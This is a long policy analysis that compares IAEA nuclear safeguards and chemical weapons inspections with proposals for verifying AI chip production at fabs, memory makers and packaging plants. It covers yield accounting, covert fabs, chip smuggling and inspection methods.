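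The IAEA has records of Iran's tagged cylinders from just before the strikes, including the quantity and enrichment of the uranium in each group. Inspectors can match intact cylinders to these records, but if the cylinders are not intact, they may have to search through concrete and steel that contain unexploded bombs and toxic uranium compounds. Former officials told Furlong, in *Veterans Of Iran Talks*, that verifying the stockpile would be a "heavy slog".

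The centrifuges are harder to account for because nobody has an up-to-date list to check them against. Inspectors could examine purchases of carbon fibre and high-strength steel, interview workshop staff and compare production records. But Iran would supply most of this evidence, and a workshop that had secretly made 500 rotors would leave them out of its records.

A fully cooperative government can make such a reconstruction possible. After South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, IAEA inspectors used operating records to work out how much highly enriched uranium its pilot plant had made since the 1970s. South Africa had given up its bombs and wanted the world to believe it, its plants were intact, and it had no reason to expect an attack.

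### North Korea: 17 years without inspectors

North Korea has expelled inspectors from Yongbyon twice. In 1994, it agreed with the United States to freeze its reactor and reprocessing plant there, and IAEA inspectors stayed to verify the freeze. In December 2002, it broke their seals, disabled their cameras and ordered them to leave. It then announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, separated plutonium from the spent fuel that inspectors had been monitoring, and tested its first bomb in October 2006. Inspectors came back in 2007 to monitor another shutdown, but North Korea expelled them again in April 2009.

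IAEA inspectors have not returned to Yongbyon, and for more than 17 years the agency has monitored the site mainly through satellite images, which can show a reactor discharging warm water or a new building going up. In 2025, Grossi reported a new building there that resembled a suspected enrichment plant at Kangson, near Pyongyang.

North Korea's plants are intact, so its unknown amount of weapons material grows every year that they run. In Iran, bombs wrecked the known enrichment plants, and the greatest worry is the uranium Iran had already enriched. Iran remains in the treaty, so the IAEA still has a legal right to go back.

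In both countries, a single government decision ended most of the access. The additional monitoring in the 2015 deal did not prevent this, because Iran controlled the mines and workshops it covered as well as the enrichment plants, and could close several to inspectors at once. Inspectors would also lose access to thousands of sites if the state expelled them. Having few sites matters more when inspectors lose only part of their access, because closing or bombing three or four plants can remove most of the useful information.

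### Declared sites as targets

Inspected nuclear sites had been military targets long before 2025. The reactor that Israel bombed at Tuwaitha in 1981 was under IAEA safeguards, and American aircraft bombed other inspected reactors there in 1991. IAEA members have passed resolutions stating that attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities violate international law. Yet Iran reported attacks on the Bushehr nuclear power plant on four occasions in March and April 2026, and a building about 350 metres from the reactor was damaged.

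It is unclear how much declarations help an attacker. Western governments knew about Natanz and Fordow before inspectors first visited them. Undeclared sites can be attacked too. In 2007, Israel destroyed a building that Syria had never declared, and the IAEA later concluded that it was very likely a reactor. But inspectors publish how much uranium a country has, and a government under attack may suspect that the details of its sites reach its enemies.

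The effect on cooperation after an attack is clearer. Inspectors need to know exactly where Iran's highly enriched uranium is, and anyone planning to bomb it would need the same information. When the strikes began in 2025, Iran told the IAEA that it had taken "special measures" to protect its nuclear materials and would explain them later. It has since argued that normal safeguards are unworkable while it is under threat. Its ambassador to the IAEA said that blaming Iran for the lost monitoring reverses cause and effect, according to PressTV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026).

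Grossi replied in February 2026 that Iran could not wait for perceived threats to be removed before meeting its legal obligations. The United States, Britain, France and Germany add that there is no technical reason to keep inspectors out, and that the agency has long been ready to return (Murphy 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Grossi and the four governments are probably right about the law. But a government that expects more bombing has a strong reason to hide its uranium whether or not it wants a weapon, so its secrecy is weaker evidence of its intentions than it would be in peacetime.

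India and Pakistan have tried to protect their nuclear sites by declaring them to each other. Under a 1988 agreement, they exchange lists of their nuclear installations every January and promise not to attack each other's. Iran has no such agreement with Israel or the United States.

### Is losing access a useful warning?

Defenders of inspections can argue that an expulsion is a much clearer warning than a few kilograms missing from a plant's accounts, because everyone hears about it within days and no one has to argue about measurement error. North Korea expelled inspectors almost four years before its first nuclear test. The inspectors' earlier work also keeps some of its value. Governments know to look for about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60% in Iran because inspectors measured nearly all of it.

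A warning is useful only if governments act on it, and they have often been slow. The IAEA's board reported North Korea to the Security Council in February 2003, but the council imposed no sanctions until 2006. The board found Iran in violation in June 2025, but four Western governments waited until September 2026 to propose a resolution reporting Iran to the council. The UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), a joint statement with the other three, describes the delay as "patience and prudence".

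Losing access can also lead governments to suspect weapons work that isn't happening. Weapons inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and stayed away for almost four years. American and British leaders came to believe that Iraq was rebuilding its weapons programmes, and they invaded in 2003. American investigators later found that Iraq had not restarted its nuclear programme. That mistake would have been harder to make if inspectors had been in the country throughout.

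Iran's cutbacks before the war were ambiguous in another way. Iran withheld recordings in 2021 and removed cameras in 2022, each time during a dispute with other governments. These steps could have been preparation for a secret plant or a way to gain leverage over sanctions. None was as dramatic as an expulsion, but together they left inspectors unable to say how many centrifuges Iran had.

The time a warning gives depends on what the state already has when inspectors leave. While Iran kept to the 2015 limits, American officials estimated that it would need about a year to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. When inspectors left in June 2025, it already had the 440.9 kg.

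## How far do AI chip plants resemble these sites?

AI chip plants are about as few as the enrichment plants and nerve-agent laboratories that inspectors already visit, and a government would find a chip plant much harder to copy in secret. But AI chips are legal, and companies have already sold millions of them.

### How many plants are there?

No agency keeps an official list of AI chip plants. Trade publications and researchers name at least 24 as of late 2026:

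| Step | Outside China | In China |
|---|---|---|
| Processor dies | 4 TSMC fabs (Tainan, Phoenix, Hsinchu, Kaohsiung) | 2 companies' fabs (SMIC, Hua Hong) and 2 pilot lines |
| High-bandwidth memory | 3 Korean sites, plus Micron's plants | At least 2 (CXMT, XMC) |
| Advanced packaging | 11 TSMC plants in Taiwan, plus smaller rivals | No reliable public count |

Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* lists the TSMC plants, and Blackridge Research's *Top 10 Largest Semiconductor Fabs in the World 2026* lists the Korean ones (SK Hynix at Icheon and Cheongju, Samsung at Pyeongtaek). Adding the plants of Micron and the smaller packaging companies, as well as China's packaging plants, would probably bring the total to 30 to 40. Samsung and Intel also have advanced fabs that could make AI processors.

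Chip makers label each generation of their technology in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for newer generations that fit more transistors in the same area. TSMC makes most AI chips on versions of its 5 nm technology, which probably only two or three plants support, according to the notes to a draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It. TSMC's Hsinchu and Kaohsiung plants are just starting to make 2 nm chips.

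China's chipmaking is a generation or more behind the leading edge. SMIC, its largest contract chipmaker, produces AI processors with 7 nm technology. According to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*, Hua Hong is expected to process several thousand 7 nm wafers a month by the end of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years* reports that two pilot lines belong to companies linked to Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips.

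These numbers are close to those for nuclear and chemical sites. The IAEA's 2019 list had 19 enrichment plants and 11 reprocessing plants, and states had declared 28 Schedule 1 facilities at the end of 2024. Chip production is also concentrated. The supply-chain study *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts Taiwan's share of leading-edge logic production at 92% and TSMC's share of advanced packaging at about 90%.

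A single chip plant can contain the equivalent of several fabs. TSMC's Tainan fab has eight "phases", each large enough to count as a fab. The company built or converted about nine phases a year in 2025 and 2026, up from an average of four, so an inspectorate's workload would grow quickly even if the number of sites stayed small.

Outsiders know where the main Chinese fabs are but not how much they make. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimated that SMIC alone could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025. Two months after that date, a Nikkei report summarised in TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) put the whole country's output below 20,000 a month. Part of the gap may be the difference between capacity and output, but inspectors inside the fabs could establish both figures by counting machines and wafers.

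### Comparing the plants

| Feature | Enrichment plant | Schedule 1 facility | AI chip plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | A small one fits in about 500 square metres | Laboratory scale | Fabs are enormous, but packaging can go into an existing factory |
| Cost and time | Fordow had no centrifuges after at least two years of building | Cheap and quick | Tens of billions of dollars and several years for a leading fab |
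| Equipment makers | Some states now make their own centrifuges | Many | Five companies have 80–85% of the market |
| Lawful output | Reactor fuel | Very little | Nearly everything, including AI chips |
| Technical change | Slow | Slow | A new generation every two or three years |
| What inspectors measure | Gas, by weight and enrichment | Small containers, by weight | Wafers, dies and finished chips, by counting |

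A new fab is hard to hide from satellites. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) used satellite images to show Huawei-linked fabs going up beside other chip plants. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests using images and electricity data to confirm that a fab has shut down. Packaging is easier to conceal because it can go into an existing building. One of TSMC's largest packaging plants, in Tainan, is a converted display factory. North Korea similarly put its centrifuge hall in part of an old fuel factory.

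Fabs also depend on very few suppliers. The five main equipment makers are American, Japanese and Dutch, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Selling the Forges of the Future*. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest patterns and cost hundreds of millions of dollars each. Enrichment once depended on a few suppliers too, but Iran gradually learned to make many of the parts itself.

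The biggest difference is in what the plants lawfully produce. At an enrichment plant, inspectors can tell permitted uranium from forbidden uranium by its enrichment. A lawful AI chip and an unlawful one can be identical, because lawfulness under the treaty would depend on who has the chip and what they run on it. Most chips have nothing to do with AI. *China's chip output jumps nearly 350% in a decade* (Wang, 2026) reports that China made 484 billion integrated circuits in 2025. *SMIC Q2 China Revenue Surges 22%!* (Gasgoo, 2026) reports that consumer electronics brought in 44% of SMIC's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and smartphones another 17%.

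Inspectors would need to tell AI chips from other chips. The notes on *If Anyone Builds It* say this is easy at present, partly because AI chips have so much high-bandwidth memory. But half of the AI chips Huawei plans to make in 2026 seem to use a slower, more ordinary kind of memory, so a rule based on today's designs could miss them.

Rapid change would also make it hard to limit a fab's equipment the way the Chemical Weapons Convention limits reaction vessels. TSMC is converting some of its 5 nm capacity to 3 nm and can reuse 85% to 90% of the machines, so an inspector who recorded every machine would still not know which generation of chip the fab was making.

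### A two-point error in the yield

Chips are separate objects, so inspectors can count them exactly instead of estimating a quantity of liquid or gas. But some dies never work, and the fab decides which ones to classify as defective, which makes the number of working chips hard to verify.

Suppose a fab starts 10,000 wafers a month, each with room for 60 large processor dies, for a total of 600,000 dies. The yield is the share of dies that work. If the true yield is 72% but the fab reports 70%, its accounts show 420,000 working dies instead of 432,000, and 12,000 a month go unrecorded.

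If each finished chip uses two dies, as in Nvidia's Blackwell design, the unrecorded dies are enough for 72,000 chips a year. *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China*, a 2023 working paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, estimated that developing a leading AI model took thousands or tens of thousands of chips.

Reprocessing plants have the same trouble with a small percentage of a very large output. But every die has a known position on a known wafer, so the numbers should balance:

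Die positions = working dies + failed dies + dies on broken wafers

Suppose a fab's operator records 12,000 working dies as failed so that it can divert them. The fab then reports 180,000 failed dies but has only 168,000. If the operator removes the working dies immediately, inspectors who count the scrap will find 12,000 missing, unless the operator adds failed dies from another product or claims to have broken 200 wafers. The operator might instead leave the working dies in the scrap and collect them later. One in 15 of the dies reported as failed would then work, and inspectors who retested 44 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one that did. Inspectors could prevent the operator from collecting the dies by watching the fab destroy its scrap.

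They would also need a rule for partly working dies, because a chip maker can switch off the faulty section of a large die and sell it as a weaker product.

The fab tests every die electrically, but it also sets the pass mark. Inspectors could retest a random sample of the month's dies themselves. To tell a 70% yield from a 72% one, they would need about 5,600 dies, less than 1% of the month's output. This assumes a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of missing the fraud, the error rates Miller used for plutonium. Inspectors should spread the sample over many wafers, since defects often cluster.

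Inspectors can make a rougher check by comparing a chip's reported yield with the yields of other products. Larger dies fail more often because they have more area in which a defect can fall. If a die yields 70%, a die half its size on the same line should yield about 84% (0.84 × 0.84 is about 0.7). If the fab reported 85% for the smaller die, that would imply 72% for the larger one, though a one-point difference would justify a question without proving that the report was false.

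Memory and packaging records provide a check on a chip plant's own count. Each Blackwell chip combines two processor dies with eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory. To finish 6,000 unrecorded chips a month, an operator would need 48,000 stacks that the memory makers had also left unrecorded, and a packaging plant that omitted the chips from its records. That would require falsifying three sets of records, possibly at three companies in two countries.

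These checks would not catch wafers that the fab never declared, the equivalent of undeclared feed at an enrichment plant. About 280 undeclared wafers a month would also produce 12,000 working dies, and the reported yield would still be accurate. Because five companies make 90% of blank wafers, inspectors could count those arriving at the fab and compare the total with the machines' logs.

*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) examines the related problem of verifying that no one has tampered with a chip during production. It finds that no single technique gives enough protection and recommends several layers of checks, with the strictest for the most critical chips.

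### Could a state build a secret fab?

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that no one can currently make frontier AI chips in a covert fab, because the fab would be too large and complex to keep secret. They expect this to stay true for the next few years.

Equipment is the main obstacle to building a fab. A wafer goes through about 5,000 steps, so even a small fab needs nearly every kind of chipmaking machine. A state can start a centrifuge plant with a few hundred machines and add more later, but a fab that lacks one essential machine can't make chips.

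A state could make AI chips without EUV machines. The Netherlands has not allowed these machines into China, so SMIC makes 7 nm chips by printing the same layer several times with older lithography machines. Even those machines are imported, and China has no equivalent in volume production, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*. In testimony to Congress, McGuire (2025) said that advanced Chinese fabs still had access to essential tools, components and servicing from US allies, which helped China maintain the advanced machines it already had. A secret fab would probably also need a steady supply of foreign spare parts for as long as it ran.

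Export controls are sometimes evaded. In February 2026, the American equipment maker Applied Materials agreed to pay over $252 million for 56 unlawful shipments to SMIC, according to Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026). The machines were worth about $126 million, roughly 1% of the cost of a leading fab. To equip a whole fab this way, a state would have to obtain far more equipment illegally without being caught.

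Secret production might not need a large fab. A line that started 1,000 wafers a month, with 60 dies on each and a poor yield of 50%, would make enough dies for 180,000 two-die chips a year. The easiest place to hide such a line is inside an existing chip plant, which already has the clean rooms, power supply, staff and deliveries. SEMI's *World Fab Watch* (2026), an industry database, lists more than 1,600 fabs, research lines and pilot lines worldwide. Most could not make advanced processors without new equipment, but inspectors who visited only 40 declared plants would need other evidence that none of the rest had been converted.

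A secret fab would be much harder to build than a secret centrifuge hall, but a secret production line in a known fab might not be. Koopmanschap and Barten write that covert fabs will become more practical if dangerous AI comes to need less computing power. They argue that hidden data centres would then be an even bigger problem, because they would be smaller than the fabs.

### Two fabs joined by a bridge

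The United States has years of experience applying export controls to some Chinese chip plants and not others. Two SMIC fabs are connected by a "wafer bridge", an automated overhead track that can carry wafers between them. Patel and colleagues describe them as effectively one fab, but American export rules treated them as separate, and in 2024 only one faced the strictest controls.

The chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024) complained in a letter that officials could refuse to license a machine for SMIC's restricted fab and then approve the same machine for the one next door. He asked for checks at every SMIC facility in China. He argued that SMIC's progress was evidence of violations, but American officials had no reliable way to see what crossed the bridge between the two fabs.

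This danger is not new. Iraq did its secret enrichment research in buildings beside the reactors that inspectors visited. An inspectorate with access would have an easier job than the export officials, because it could put a camera on the bridge. It would still have to monitor everywhere that wafers or machines could be moved.

Patel and colleagues go further and argue that regulators should treat all fabs in China as interchangeable, since a company can have a machine delivered to a warehouse and then install it anywhere. Some American lawmakers agree. A 2026 bill, the MATCH Act, would shift controls from individual plants towards companies and their affiliates, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology*. The bill would cover every fab run by five Chinese companies.

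### The dies that TSMC made for Huawei

Huawei has not been able to buy freely from TSMC since 2020. In 2023 and 2024, it got TSMC dies through Sophgo, a Chinese design company that ordered them as its own product. The Japan Times (2025) reported that TSMC had made nearly 3 million chips that matched Sophgo's order and probably ended up with Huawei. *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* (Tom's Hardware) reports that officials gave a Washington research centre a figure of more than 2 million dies.

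The hypothetical fab that misreports its yield would need about 14 years to divert 2 million dies at 12,000 a month. Yet an inspector who counted every wafer at TSMC might have found nothing wrong, because TSMC made the dies openly and the deception was about who the customer was. The scheme became known in October 2024, when the research company TechInsights took apart a Huawei processor.

The United States responded in January 2025 with a rule that requires chip makers to presume that any chip of 16 nm or below is a restricted AI chip, unless an exception applies. In a 2026 letter, the chairman of the House Select Committee on China said that the rule had worked so far but that a later policy change had left its legal status unclear.

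Huawei's memory supply shows a similar weakness in counting parts. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026:

| Source of memory | Chips |
|---|---|
| Slower, ordinary memory | 750,000 |
| Foreign high-bandwidth memory from stockpiles or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| Other smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 |

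If these estimates are right, an inspector who counted this year's high-bandwidth memory at the Chinese plants could account for only 16% of Huawei's chips. Chinese companies had stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks of this memory before the United States restricted sales in December 2024. Inspectors would have to find such stockpiles on their first day, or their memory count would miss the chips that used them.

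### Millions of chips are already in use

Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of them to a company but have found the buildings for only about 15%. Hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner. If the number is 500,000, that is about seven years of chips from the fab with the false yield.

Inspectors at a fab could do nothing about chips made before inspections began. A state could join a treaty and hide some of its existing stock, as Syria did in 2013 when it declared part of its chemical arsenal and kept the rest. Hidden chips are an easier problem than hidden plutonium in one respect, because chips usually become outdated within a few years, while plutonium can stay usable in weapons for generations. If inspectors kept control of new production, the old stock would gradually matter less.

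Chips also have no agreed equivalent of the significant quantity. CNAS came close in 2023 when it asked how many smuggled chips would be too many, and suggested keeping the flow to China to tens or hundreds a year. It also gave a formula for finding missing chips by random inspection:

Inspections needed = ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *N*/*S*)

Here *S* is the total number of chips, *N* is the number missing and *p* is the chance of finding at least one missing chip. The number of inspections needed depends heavily on the choice of *N*. With a million chips in use, 229 inspections give a 90% chance of finding at least one missing chip if 10,000 are gone. The same chance requires about 2,300 inspections if 1,000 are gone, and about 23,000 if 100 are gone.

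A count of chips might not be the right measure either, since one chip can do many times the work of another. Epoch AI converts chips into equivalents of Nvidia's H100, a widely used model from 2022. By its figures for 2026, 10,000 H100-equivalents is about 17,000 Huawei chips or about 2,600 new Nvidia ones. The number of chips needed for a dangerous AI system could also fall as chips and training methods improve, whereas eight kilograms of plutonium will stay as dangerous as it is today.

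Negotiators also could not copy the Schedule 1 solution of limiting each country to a tiny amount. The convention can limit each country to a tonne of nerve agent because almost no one has a peaceful use for it. Nvidia will sell an estimated 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, and buyers want more. Checks that delayed shipments would cost money, so governments would be under pressure to keep them light.

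### The dispute over the uranium comparison

Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that AI resembles nuclear technology in two ways. Both rely on an input that is hard to produce and that governments could regulate, chips for AI and uranium for nuclear technology. Both also need large facilities that outsiders can detect. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could track every new AI chip, or stop production altogether if tracking failed, because there are so few fabs, memory makers and packaging plants.

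In Belfield's version, however, AI training corresponds to enrichment and chips to uranium, so the data centre rather than the fab corresponds to the enrichment plant. A fab is perhaps closest to a workshop that makes centrifuges, since a chip is a machine its owner can use repeatedly. Rotor counts at Iran's workshops supplemented the inspections at Natanz and Fordow but could not have replaced them. Similarly, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025), a draft treaty, calls for continuous checks on how declared data centres use their chips.

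The main argument against the comparison is that the resemblance may not last. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, accepts the IAEA as a model in one respect, arguing that chips should reveal tampering rather than be impossible to tamper with. But Ansari warns that chip production may not stay concentrated for long. More efficient algorithms and training spread over many sites would also weaken any system that relies on controlling chips. China reportedly wants to raise its output of 7 nm and 5 nm wafers to 100,000 within one to two years, and some of TrendForce's sources mention another 500,000 by 2030. If several Chinese companies succeed, there will be more plants to verify, and more of them will be in China, where the United States cannot carry out inspections today.

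Epoch AI's forecasts suggest that this may take a while. Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and about 1% in 2028 if Huawei uses only Chinese high-bandwidth memory. This supports Koopmanschap and Barten's view of who dominates the market. The forecasts are less reassuring for a treaty, because absolute amounts would matter. Huawei's forecast output for 2026 is equivalent to 880,000 H100s, enough for 88 clusters of 10,000.

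Timing matters most for proposals that depend on new chips with built-in monitoring. Ansari cites an estimate that these chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become common. Inspectors could start counting wafers, scrap and finished packages before then.

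## What have AI verification proposals borrowed, and what would inspecting chip plants take?

Most proposals for verifying AI agreements concentrate on data centres, where companies run the chips, and devote a few pages to the plants that make the chips. Those pages borrow from nuclear safeguards, chemical inspections and Cold War missile treaties, but include much less about how an inspector would work inside a chip plant or what the inspections would cost.

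### From an early sketch to a draft treaty

In 2023, Baker sketched a system to account for AI chips, using methods nuclear inspectors had already tried. A state could make chips secretly by under-reporting the output of declared machines, hiding extra machines in a declared fab or building a secret fab. To catch under-reporting, inspectors would put instruments on the machines, track the fab's purchases and check what leaves it. They would look for hidden machines by comparing the building with its plans, and for secret fabs by using satellites, suppliers' sales records and challenge inspections. Each route would face at least two checks, and the state would still have to house and run the chips secretly. Baker offers this as proof that a reliable system is possible, not as a recommendation.

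Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, list fab inspections as one of ten methods. Inspectors would count the lithography machines, estimate the plant's maximum output from its floor area, and examine some chips midway through production. They cite as precedents OPCW inspections and the planned inspections under the nuclear test ban treaty, which could cover up to 1,000 square kilometres. Both show that states will agree to inspections on their territory, but searching open country for signs of an explosion has little in common with checking a factory's output.

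Inspecting chip plants matters more if inspectors would struggle to find the chips later. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think following chips from the plant is more reliable than searching for secret data centres, partly because developers are learning to spread training across many small sites. They want governments to register chip plants, document every transfer of chips and components, and admit inspectors who can install cameras and interview staff.

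*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, July 2025) emphasises data centres instead. It concludes that within a few years states could verify compliance with rules on the computing done there, if they made a serious effort to build and install the necessary hardware. Even then, inspectors would need to know whether a state had chips elsewhere, and production accounts are one way to find out.

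Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose attaching a small "guarantee processor" to each AI chip to report or restrict what the chip does. Inspectors at chip plants would then have to confirm that nobody had tampered with this processor during production, as well as count the chips.

The most demanding proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Its article on chip production would require monitoring from the fabrication of processors and memory until the finished chips are in a declared data centre. Any plant that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The proposal's main precedent for monitoring factories is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which let American and Soviet inspectors watch missile plants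 in each other's countries for 13 years. According to the article's notes, it is harder to tell what a chip does from the outside than to recognise a missile. The notes leave the monitoring methods to an annex that does not yet exist.

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines 24 tools that the IAEA uses. The agency compares what a state reports with what inspectors find and what other sources reveal. Krawec's examples concern AI developers and data centres, but the approach would also suit a chip plant, since inspectors could compare its declared output with their own counts and with customs records. Krawec rates a public database of open sources as highly feasible, but compulsory hardware inventories as much less so, because no agency has the power to demand them.

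Ansari rates physical inspections and restrictions on chipmaking equipment as possible today, and a full system of production controls as possible after some more engineering. One plan Ansari describes would borrow from Good Manufacturing Practice, the quality rules for medicine factories.

### Surprise visits along an agreed route

Commercial enrichment plants let inspectors into the centrifuge halls within two hours, along a route agreed in advance. A similar route through a fab might start at the blank wafer store, pass through the lithography area and end at the test floor and the scrap store. Inspectors would compare the machines with a declared list and look for new doors or overhead tracks to neighbouring buildings. They would also scan the labels on some of the sealed pods that carry wafers around the plant.

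Slow chip production helps inspectors because a random visit is more likely to take place while an illicit batch is being made. If a batch takes 90 days, four random visits a year have a 68% chance of including at least one during production, and 12 visits have a 97% chance. At an enrichment plant, where misuse might last only 30 days, the same visits would have a much lower chance.

However, an inspector could walk past an illicit batch without recognising it, because the pods all look alike. Daily "mailbox" declarations, like those used at enrichment plants, could solve this. A fab's software already tracks its wafers from machine to machine. Each day, the operator could send inspectors a hash, a short code calculated from the full production record. The hash would reveal nothing useful about the record, but changing the record later would change the hash. During a visit, inspectors would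 check that the record matched the hash and then look up the pods they had chosen. A pod missing from the record would be like an undeclared cylinder of uranium.

Chip makers have commercial reasons to keep such records anyway. *Silicon Provenance*, from the chip industry's trade association SEMI, describes a "digital thread" from raw wafer to final device that helps companies investigate faults and detect tampering.

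Contamination is a bigger worry in a fab than in a centrifuge hall. People shed skin flakes and fibres that can ruin a circuit, which is one reason wafers travel in sealed pods. Inspectors would need clean-room suits and training, and they would probably have to leave their instruments under seal at the plant between visits. They would also lose one of their best tools, the swipe sample, for which Baker sees no obvious equivalent in AI.

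### Resident inspectors and checks at the gate

Under the INF Treaty, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors lived beside an American plant in Utah. Each side could keep up to 30 inspectors at the other's plant. They could weigh any vehicle leaving the plant that was large enough to carry a relevant missile, and sometimes x-ray it. They did not need to follow production inside, because a missile is too large to carry out by hand.

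Chips are much easier to carry. An 8-square-centimetre processor die cut from a wafer about 0.8 mm thick weighs around 1.5 g. The 12,000 working dies that a fab could hide each month by misreporting its yield would weigh about 18 kg and fit in a suitcase. Gate inspectors would therefore have to check bags, rubbish and small parcels as well as lorries. They could share the operator's scanners but would need their own cameras to confirm that the guards used the scanners.

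Gate checks would detect incoming machines more easily, since many weigh several tonnes. They would also work better at packaging plants, where finished chips are larger than bare dies and can carry serial numbers. Aarne and Petrie suggest shipping components between plants in packaging that shows whether anyone has opened it.

Inspectors who stayed at the plant could respond to an alarm within minutes and watch staff destroy scrap. Under the draft agreement, a broken AI chip in a data centre counts as a working one until officials certify its destruction. Inspectors could apply the same rule to failed dies at a fab.

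### Sealed instruments on the production line

The lithography machine is a good place for a sealed counter, because a wafer must return to it for layer after layer of the circuit. Each time, the machine shines light through or off a mask, a plate that carries the pattern for that layer. A counter could record the time of each exposure and the mask's serial number without recording the pattern.

If an AI processor needs 80 exposures per wafer and a fab declares 10,000 wafers a month, the counters should show 800,000 exposures. Making 280 secret wafers, enough for the same 12,000 dies, would add 22,400 exposures, or 2.8%. The operator might attribute these to rework, in which staff strip off a faulty layer and print it again. Without a reliable figure for normal rework, inspectors would face the same problem as with a false yield.

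An operator could also put a phone chip's serial number on an AI chip's mask. To detect this, inspectors would have to examine some of the chips. Aarne and Petrie propose testing about one finished device in 1,000 and imaging some of those in detail. If 1,000 devices had been altered, testing at this rate would have a 63% chance of catching at least one. With 100 altered devices, the chance would be below 10%. This rate might be enough to detect large-scale chip diversion, but stealing a powerful AI model might take only one compromised device.

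Aarne and Petrie also suggest locking machines so that they can make only an approved design, unless a representative of the international body authorises a change. They propose this for guarantee processor plants, which could each make a single product. Locking machines would be much more disruptive at a contract chipmaker such as TSMC, which makes many customers' designs on the same machines. A sealed log would be more practical there.

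The log would also reveal how productive the fab was. Two-bit reports, which Goldston and colleagues suggest for enrichment monitors, could limit this disclosure by keeping the raw data at the plant.

### Facility agreements and two sets of secrets

A facility agreement for a chip plant, like the ones for Schedule 1 sites, could cover the inspectors' route, the clean-room rules they follow, the instruments they use, and who pays if an inspection ruins wafers.

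The inspection rules would also have to say which products inspectors may follow, because the same plants make chips for phones and computers. According to the notes to the draft agreement, monitoring would have little effect on those chips because inspectors could easily tell them from AI chips. That claim is less convincing for half-made wafers, which have only part of their circuitry and no memory attached. Registering which product each set of masks is for would let inspectors follow AI wafers from the first exposure.

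Secrecy is harder to manage at a chip plant than at an enrichment plant because both the chipmaker and its customers have secrets to protect. The chipmaker guards its recipes, such as the temperatures, gases and machine settings that determine how many dies work. Customers guard their designs, often from each other. Inspectors could do most of their work without learning either, but to detect false scrap reports they would need to know the yield, which is the share of dies that work. The yield is one of a chipmaker's most valuable secrets because customers could use it to bargain over prices and rivals could use it to judge the chipmaker's progress.

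Ilhan and colleagues suggest using neutral third parties as verifiers and sharing data in ways that protect privacy. For example, a neutral accountant might hold the yield figures and tell the inspectorate only whether the die count balanced. This would work only if the governments on both sides trusted the accountant.

Chip makers would probably resist even a careful inspection system, because they would bear the risk of leaks and delays while everyone shared the benefits. But they might accept one to avoid a possible production ban, just as Krawec thinks AI developers may voluntarily disclose more to avoid stricter laws.

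Inspection would cost less if fabs were designed for it from the start. Companies now building fabs could include camera positions, cable routes and a single guarded exit for little extra money, while adding them to a working clean room would create construction dust beside the production line. The draft agreement cites the IAEA's guidelines for designing nuclear plants as a model.

### Capping capacity

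Under the draft agreement, a council led by the United States and China could limit how many AI chips the world makes each year. The limit would let companies replace ageing chips and expand modestly, but would stop any country from stockpiling chips before leaving the agreement.

A limit on lithography machines would be the closest equivalent at a fab to the Chemical Weapons Convention's limit on reaction vessels. If one of ASML's EUV machines exposes 150 wafers an hour, runs 70% of the time and must expose each wafer 20 times, it can support production of about 3,800 wafers a month. A fab with five such machines could make no more than about 19,000 wafers a month, regardless of its records.

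A limit on the number of chipmaking machines would cap the production of wafers of all kinds, so a fab that makes phone chips could still switch some of its capacity to AI processors. The first illicit chips would be ready several months later. Negotiators could prevent that by allowing fewer machines, but that would also reduce phone production.

A cap on advanced packaging would do less damage to other industries, because AI chips use much of the capacity for joining processors to high-bandwidth memory. But packaging lines are easier to hide, so the cap would also need accurate accounting of memory and processor dies to ensure that a secret line had nothing to package.

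### Tracking the lithography machines

EUV machines are easier to track than chips. ASML has sold only a few hundred, they arrive in many crates, and specialists have to install and service them. Inspectors could keep accounts of the machines, like those kept for centrifuge rotors in Iran. There are so few that inspectors could see every one each year instead of a sample. Scher and Thiergart think tracking critical equipment such as EUV machines would probably make it feasible to prevent secret chip production for years.

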